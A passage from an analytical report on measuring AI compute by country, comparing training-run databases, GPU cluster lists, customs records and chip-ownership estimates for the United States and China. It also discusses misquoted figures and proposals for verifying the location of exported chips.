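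The current year's share is especially unreliable. If training compute grows smoothly at fivefold a year, runs published by August 7 account for only about 41% of the full year's total. One large model published in the autumn can then use more compute than all the models published before the summer combined.

### Reinforcement learning

Both formulas work best for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers now often do a lot of reinforcement learning afterward, and the compute for this stage is harder to estimate. In it, the model attempts many problems and the training reinforces whatever led to success.

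To use the formula based on the model, an analyst has to know how many tokens the model generated in its attempts and how many of those the developer used for training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six more. The total for each generated token is therefore about eight operations per parameter if the developer trains on every attempt, and about 2.6 if it trains on a tenth of them.

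The hardware method has the same problem with utilization, because chips generating text run further below their rated speed than chips doing pretraining. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The same number of chip-hours of reinforcement learning could therefore mean 20 times as much training compute at 20% utilization as at 1%.

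Benchmark scores don't help much in estimating training compute either. Epoch AI doesn't use them for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which score higher than their training compute alone would predict because they spend extra compute working through each answer.

### Compute that never goes into a final run

The database counts the run that produced each released model. Developers also use compute for experiments, generating training data, and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of each company's research and development spending on compute went to final training runs.

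| Company | Period of spending | R&D spending on compute | Share for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (China) | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (China) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies differ in the share of their research and development compute that goes to final training runs, which distorts national comparisons. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on compute for research and development, but only about 15 times as much on final runs. If other developers in each country resembled these two, a database of training runs would understate the American lead over China by more than half.

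The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the MiniMax figure includes a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, its share for final runs falls to 12.2%. Denain and Wu also note that these are shares of spending, and that a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than one spent on final runs.

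None of these percentages includes the compute that companies use to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At Denain and Wu's rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, a run the size of Grok 4 would cost about $0.5 to $1.1 billion on H100s, so Anthropic's spending that quarter could have paid for between 9 and 19 such runs.

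At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most compute, all American, together used less than half of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

By a rough calculation, the database covers very little of the world's compute. Ten million H100s, fewer than the world had in mid-2025, would perform about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization. The 25 training runs on Epoch AI's list span several years and add up to about 1% of that, so the database covers a far smaller share of compute than the lists of clusters and data centers do.

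A country's share of training compute is a poor estimate of its share of all AI compute, because a country whose companies mostly run existing models, or use AI for recommendations and advertising, can have many chips but no entry in the database.

### Who can train at the frontier

Training runs are direct evidence of whether any developer in a country can bring together enough chips for one very large run, which chip counts don't show. By mid-2025, developers in only four countries had publicly released models that Epoch AI estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP: seven companies in the United States, three in China, one in France and one in Saudi Arabia.

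Reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold no longer requires many chips. About 3,300 H100s can do it in 90 days at 40% utilization. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 23,536 GPUs, could do it in under two weeks if each GPU is about as fast as an H100. Jupiter counts toward the compute located in Germany even if no German developer ever uses it for such a run.

A developer's country may also differ from the country that supplies its chips. Ríos and colleagues report that Mistral has trained on Nvidia chips through CoreWeave, so some of the compute credited to France came from an American cloud company. They also cite reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V4 model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, after using only Nvidia chips for V3. Estimates of Huawei's output don't show whether leading developers use its chips for training.

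Analysts can also use the database to estimate how far one group of developers is behind another. In data through January 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest Chinese language model runs had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold elsewhere. At that rate, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to reach the level others had already reached. Another reasonable way to fit the trend gave growth rates of 3.5-fold for Chinese models and 4.3-fold for others, and a delay of about a year and a half.

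As of mid-2025, the largest Chinese run on Epoch AI's list was Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a thirteenth of Grok-3's compute. Epoch AI estimated GLM-4-Plus's compute from benchmark scores, so the true gap could easily be twice or half as large.

China had enough chips in total for a much larger run. A run the size of Grok-3's takes about 150,000 H100s, less than a tenth of China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, running for 90 days at 40% utilization. But no Chinese site that analysts have measured has that many. If Huawei used all 81,000 H100-equivalents at its Horinger campus for one run at the same utilization, matching Grok-3 would take about five and a half months.

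## Why published national shares disagree

Analysts have put China's share of the world's AI compute at 15% based on the list of GPU clusters that Pilz and colleagues compiled, 10% based on customs records, and 5% based on estimates of who owns the chips. Researchers at Epoch AI worked on all three figures. The table lists these with the other main estimates.

| Estimate | United States | China | Date | Stock or flow | Unit | Chips assigned by | Coverage | Smuggled chips |
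| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU clusters | 75% | 15% | March 2025 | Stock | 16-bit FLOP/s | Location | 10% to 20% | Only in clusters on the list |
| Chip owners | 79% to 90% | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Stock | 8-bit H100-equivalents | Owner's headquarters | Over 90% | Not in China's figure |
| Customs records | 72% | About 10% | 2022 to mid-2026 | Flow, added up | H100-equivalents | Location | Nearly all | Probably many |
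| Customs records, latest half-year | 78% | | First half of 2026 | Flow | H100-equivalents | Location | Nearly all | Probably many |
| ChinaTalk, chips in China | | 9% | End of 2025 | Stock | H100-equivalents | Location | China only | 452,000 H100-equivalents |
| ChinaTalk, with rented chips | | 14% | End of 2025 | Stock | H100-equivalents | User | China only | 452,000 H100-equivalents |
| China's industry ministry | | 8% | End of 2025 | Stock | 16-bit FLOP/s | Location | China only | Unknown |
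| Training runs above 10^25 FLOP | 90% | 7% | Through mid-2025 | Flow | FLOP | Developer's headquarters | About 1% | Not applicable |

### China's three figures at one date

Most of the gap between 15% and the other two figures comes from uneven coverage, since the cluster list covered 20% of China's compute by IDC's count but only about 12% of the world's. IDC's total for China at the end of 2024 is about 733,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's world total for the same date is about 6.7 million, a third of its total a year later, so China's share was about 11%. That is probably a little high, because IDC's total includes processors installed before 2022 and Epoch AI's does not. IDC's figure for the end of 2021 was about 157,000 H100-equivalents, and subtracting it lowers China's share to about 9%.

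The list therefore overstated China's share by four to six percentage points. Pilz and colleagues thought their national shares were robust because they estimated coverage of 10% to 20% for both China and the world. But coverage could differ enough within that range to distort the shares substantially, and they found no reliable total for any other country to check against.

Using a later date lowers the share again. China's compute more than doubled during 2025 by the official counts, but the world's tripled, so China's share fell to 8% by the end of the year.

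The 5% figure needs corrections in the other direction. The next table starts from the chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 and adds what the ownership database leaves out.

| Step | China's H100-equivalents | World's H100-equivalents | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips that Chinese companies own | 1.05 million | 20.0 million | 5.3% |
| Add Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | 1.71 million | 20.0 million | 8.6% |
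| Add chips from small Chinese designers | 1.91 million | 20.2 million | 9.5% |
| Use ChinaTalk's higher counts for the rest | 2.03 million | 20.2 million | 10.0% |
| Move the date to mid-2026 | 2.8 million | 32.3 million | 8.7% |

Smuggling accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in China's share from 5.3% to 10%. Counting chips by location instead of ownership makes a large difference to the United States' share but almost none to China's, because Epoch AI thinks most of the chips Chinese companies own are in China.

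The estimate in the last row is the roughest. It assumes that Huawei made half of its expected 2026 output by June, that smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, and that smaller designers added 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Customs records give about 10% for the same period, which leaves a little over one percentage point without a clear explanation. Rounding could account for some of it. If the customs estimate counts Hong Kong as part of China, the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting there would add almost two points. Smuggling above the median estimate would also close the gap, as would ordinary servers wrongly counted as AI servers.

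China's official count is harder to reconcile with the other estimates. It implies that China had about 7% of the world's AI compute in June 2026, while adding up the parts gives 8.7% and customs data gives 10%. The ministry would undercount by about this much if it missed most smuggled chips or many small data centers.

The American figures of 75% and 72% are close partly by luck. The customs records imply only about 68% through 2025, so at the date of the cluster list the customs method would probably have given the United States a share several points below 75%.

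### Which errors cancel

A country's share moves only when the percentage error in its own compute differs from the percentage error in everyone else's. For small errors:

change in share ≈ s × (1 − s) × (error in the country's compute − error in the rest of the world's)

Here s is the country's share.

An error in the assumed Nvidia prices comes close to this. If the true prices were 17% lower than Epoch AI assumes, the same revenue would have bought 20% more chips in every country. Nvidia made about two-thirds of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and about 0.44 million of the 1.05 million that Chinese companies own. Huawei made most of the rest of the Chinese-owned total, about 0.59 million.

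| Case | World's H100-equivalents | China's H100-equivalents | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As estimated | 20.0 million | 1.05 million | 5.3% |
| 20% more Nvidia chips everywhere | 22.7 million | 1.14 million | 5.0% |
| 20% more Huawei chips | 20.1 million | 1.17 million | 5.8% |

The Nvidia error adds about 23 times as much compute as the Huawei error but moves China's share less than half as far. The Nvidia error doesn't cancel completely when the share is calculated, because Nvidia supplies a smaller part of China's compute than of other countries'.

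An error in the estimate of Google's chips changes only one national total, the American one. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. If the American share is 79% at the central estimate, it is 78.0% at the low end and 79.5% at the high end. The share moves by only 1.5 percentage points because the United States already has most of the world's compute, so extra American chips raise the world total by almost as large a percentage as the American total.

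The same reasoning applies to comparisons between owners. Epoch AI warns that two companies' intervals for Nvidia compute can overlap even when there is little doubt about which company has more. Each interval includes the uncertainty about Nvidia's total chip sales, and an error in that total would raise or lower both companies' estimates together.

### Misquoted figures

People still cite the early-2025 cluster share as current, although Pilz and colleagues dated their figures to March 2025 and stated the list's low coverage in the summary and under the charts.

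In a Federal Reserve note, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, Haag (2025) gave the shares from a later version of the list as 74% and 14%, and described the United States as "controlling" 74% of global high-end AI compute. The coverage appears only in a note under the chart. Haag warns in an appendix that indicators of China's high-end compute are unreliable.

The next link is a chart from MUFG, a Japanese bank. The other data in the same set of charts run to January 2026. According to the chart's caption, the United States "currently controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute". The chart gives China 15%, is labeled "2025-26 estimates" and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. Another chart in the set uses 75% as the American share of all data center computing power.

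The 75% figure describes where a sample of clusters was hosted in March 2025, but it came to be presented as a share of the world's compute that a country controls today. The change of date is the most misleading. The clusters on the list had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 2% of the 48 million the world would have in December 2026 at recent growth rates. The true share may still be close to 75%, but a list that old is hardly evidence for it.

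Other writers repeated the figures with only some of their labels. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the 75% and 15% with the right date, May 2025, and the right subject, GPU clusters. But it doesn't state their coverage, and it describes cluster performance as a measure of how well the chips work together, when it is only the sum of their rated speeds. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) dates the US share of three-quarters to May 2025 in its introduction. Later it says the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute "in 2025", directly after giving Google's one-quarter share, which comes from the ownership database. 何 changes the date of the 75% to the end of 2025.

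Published shares can differ even when they come from the same dataset. *Compute Power by Geography*, by Visuals for Humans, uses 482 of Epoch AI's clusters and gives the United States 77.6% of "global" 16-bit performance and China 10.8%. China's share is more than three points below the 14.1% in the May 2025 data because the two calculations include different records from the same list.

According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%. The 70% matches Epoch AI's figure for five hyperscalers, which leaves out CoreWeave, SpaceX and every other American owner. The 10% is about twice Epoch's figure for Chinese companies, though it fits estimates that include smuggled chips. If those are the sources, the essay uses a narrow definition for the United States and a broad one for China, and so understates the American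 lead.

The claim that the two countries together have 90% has even less support. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, also in Foreign Affairs, write that the United States and China "command 90 percent of global computing power". They don't define "command", name a source, or limit the claim to AI compute.

The 90% figure most likely comes from the cluster list, where the two countries' shares are 75% and 15%. Winter-Levy also co-wrote *The Compute Coalition*, which cites those shares. The figure could also come from the University of Oxford's count of cloud regions. AllMind AI's *Global AI gap widens as compute power divides nations, economies* summarizes that count as showing that the two countries control over 90% of the world's large AI data centers.

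The Oxford count can't show each country's share of computing power because it ignores the size of the hubs. According to the NZ Herald, the researchers looked at the customer websites of nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe. American companies ran 87 of the hubs they found, almost two-thirds, and Chinese companies ran 39, which together make up about 95%. But Futurism reports that the same research found 28 hubs located in the European Union, 26 in the United States and 22 in China, so only about 36% of the hubs are in the United States or China.

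Better data support the 90% figure when compute is counted by owner, but not when it is counted by location. American and Chinese companies own between 88% and 96% of the world's AI compute, including smuggled chips. Customs records indicate that 82% is located in the two countries. The difference matters for the essay's argument, which is about countries such as France, India and the United Kingdom. Countries other than the United States and China host about 18% of the compute, nearly twice the 10% implied by the 90% figure, though American companies own much of it.

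### A forecast built on these shares

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that the world's AI data centers will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. In its default scenario, China has around 15% of the 2031 total, Europe slightly above 5%, and other countries besides the United States around 11%. The United States has the remaining share, a bit less than 70%.

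The American share is what remains after subtracting the other three, so if their total is too high, the American share is too low by the same amount. The other three are also based on different rules. China's starting share of 11.5% comes from Epoch AI's database of owners. Europe's future share comes from a list of data centers on European soil, whoever owns them, so an American company's site in France counts as European.

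China's starting share also leaves out smuggled chips, because the database excludes them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 449,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. Most of these draw 700 to 1,000 watts each, so together they would draw about 0.35 gigawatts, compared with roughly 13 gigawatts for all the world's AI chips. Including them would raise China's share by nearly three percentage points, to about 14%, so China may already be close to the share that Europe 2031 expects it to reach in five years.

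The choice of unit, gigawatts or H100-equivalents, matters more. Europe 2031 explains in a footnote that China's share is 11.5% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese hardware uses more power for the same work. By these figures, chips in China provide about 40% as much compute per watt as chips elsewhere, which agrees with the 2.5-fold gap between Huawei's Horinger campus and Colossus 2. If that ratio still holds in 2031, China's 15% of the power will be about 7% of the rated compute, and the American share will be about 76%.

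Europe 2031 justifies measuring capacity in gigawatts by saying that energy planners need that unit and that Europe and the United States use the same hardware. Gigawatts are a fair way to compare those two, but the 15% figure for China is off by a factor of two as a measure of its computing power.

Europe's 5% is less well supported than it looks, because it doesn't seem to come from the project's own list of sites. That list implies about 2 gigawatts in Europe at the end of 2026, which would be only 3% of the world's capacity if that capacity grows 2.2-fold this year, the rate the forecast gives for today. Europe 2031 describes the 5% as a decline from the 6% to 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Those analysts may have used the GPU cluster list, where the European Union's 4.8% and Norway's 1.8% add up to 6.6%.

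The 11% share for other countries depends on announcements. That share would be about 41 gigawatts in 2031, but the gigawatt-scale projects that Europe 2031 names, from the United Arab Emirates to Brazil, total 24 gigawatts. Europe 2031 acknowledges that companies may never build some announced sites and that its European list may miss others.

### What direct measurement would add

Most of these disagreements would shrink if someone counted chips at their actual locations. The proposal with the most political support is to check where chips are after export. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, could require periodic location checks on advanced chips and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion.

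CSET's researchers judged physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* includes video inspections among the options that regulators could introduce within about a year, but CSET considers them not secure enough.

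A ping-based check measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to a chip and back. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometers away, so it can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,500 kilometers from the server. A slow answer is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network may be slow.

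CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in none of them did physical inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a follow-up because pings have serious limitations.

For measurement, the main benefit would be a better estimate of smuggling, because a random sample would replace Epoch AI's guess about how much smuggling investigators detect. If Nvidia checked 10,000 randomly chosen exported chips and found 3% of them out of place, the sampling error would be only about a third of a percentage point. In practice the result would be less exact, because some chips wouldn't respond, and a chip switched off in a Malaysian warehouse looks the same as one a smuggler has disconnected.

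The checks would also cover only some of the world's chips. American rules don't cover Huawei's chips, and chips installed in the United States aren't exports. Older chips would be a temporary problem, because at recent growth rates the chips sold in the latest two years make up most of the world's total.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, recommends combining location checks with a central record of chips. If that record listed each chip's model, owner and address, it would supply information that location checks leave out. An analyst could then calculate national shares by location and by ownership from the same data, without inferring chip counts from prices, product codes or cooling towers.

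Neither tool would show who uses a chip, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. The article also argues that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale. That objection applies less to occasional checks, which are enough for a count.

Reporting rules for data centers could cover how chips are used if operators had to list their chips, name their largest customers and report how busy the chips are. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources stood idle, and a count of installed chips would include the idle ones. Operators would resist publishing such details, but calculating national shares doesn't require that. A government could keep the individual reports confidential and publish one total for each chip model.
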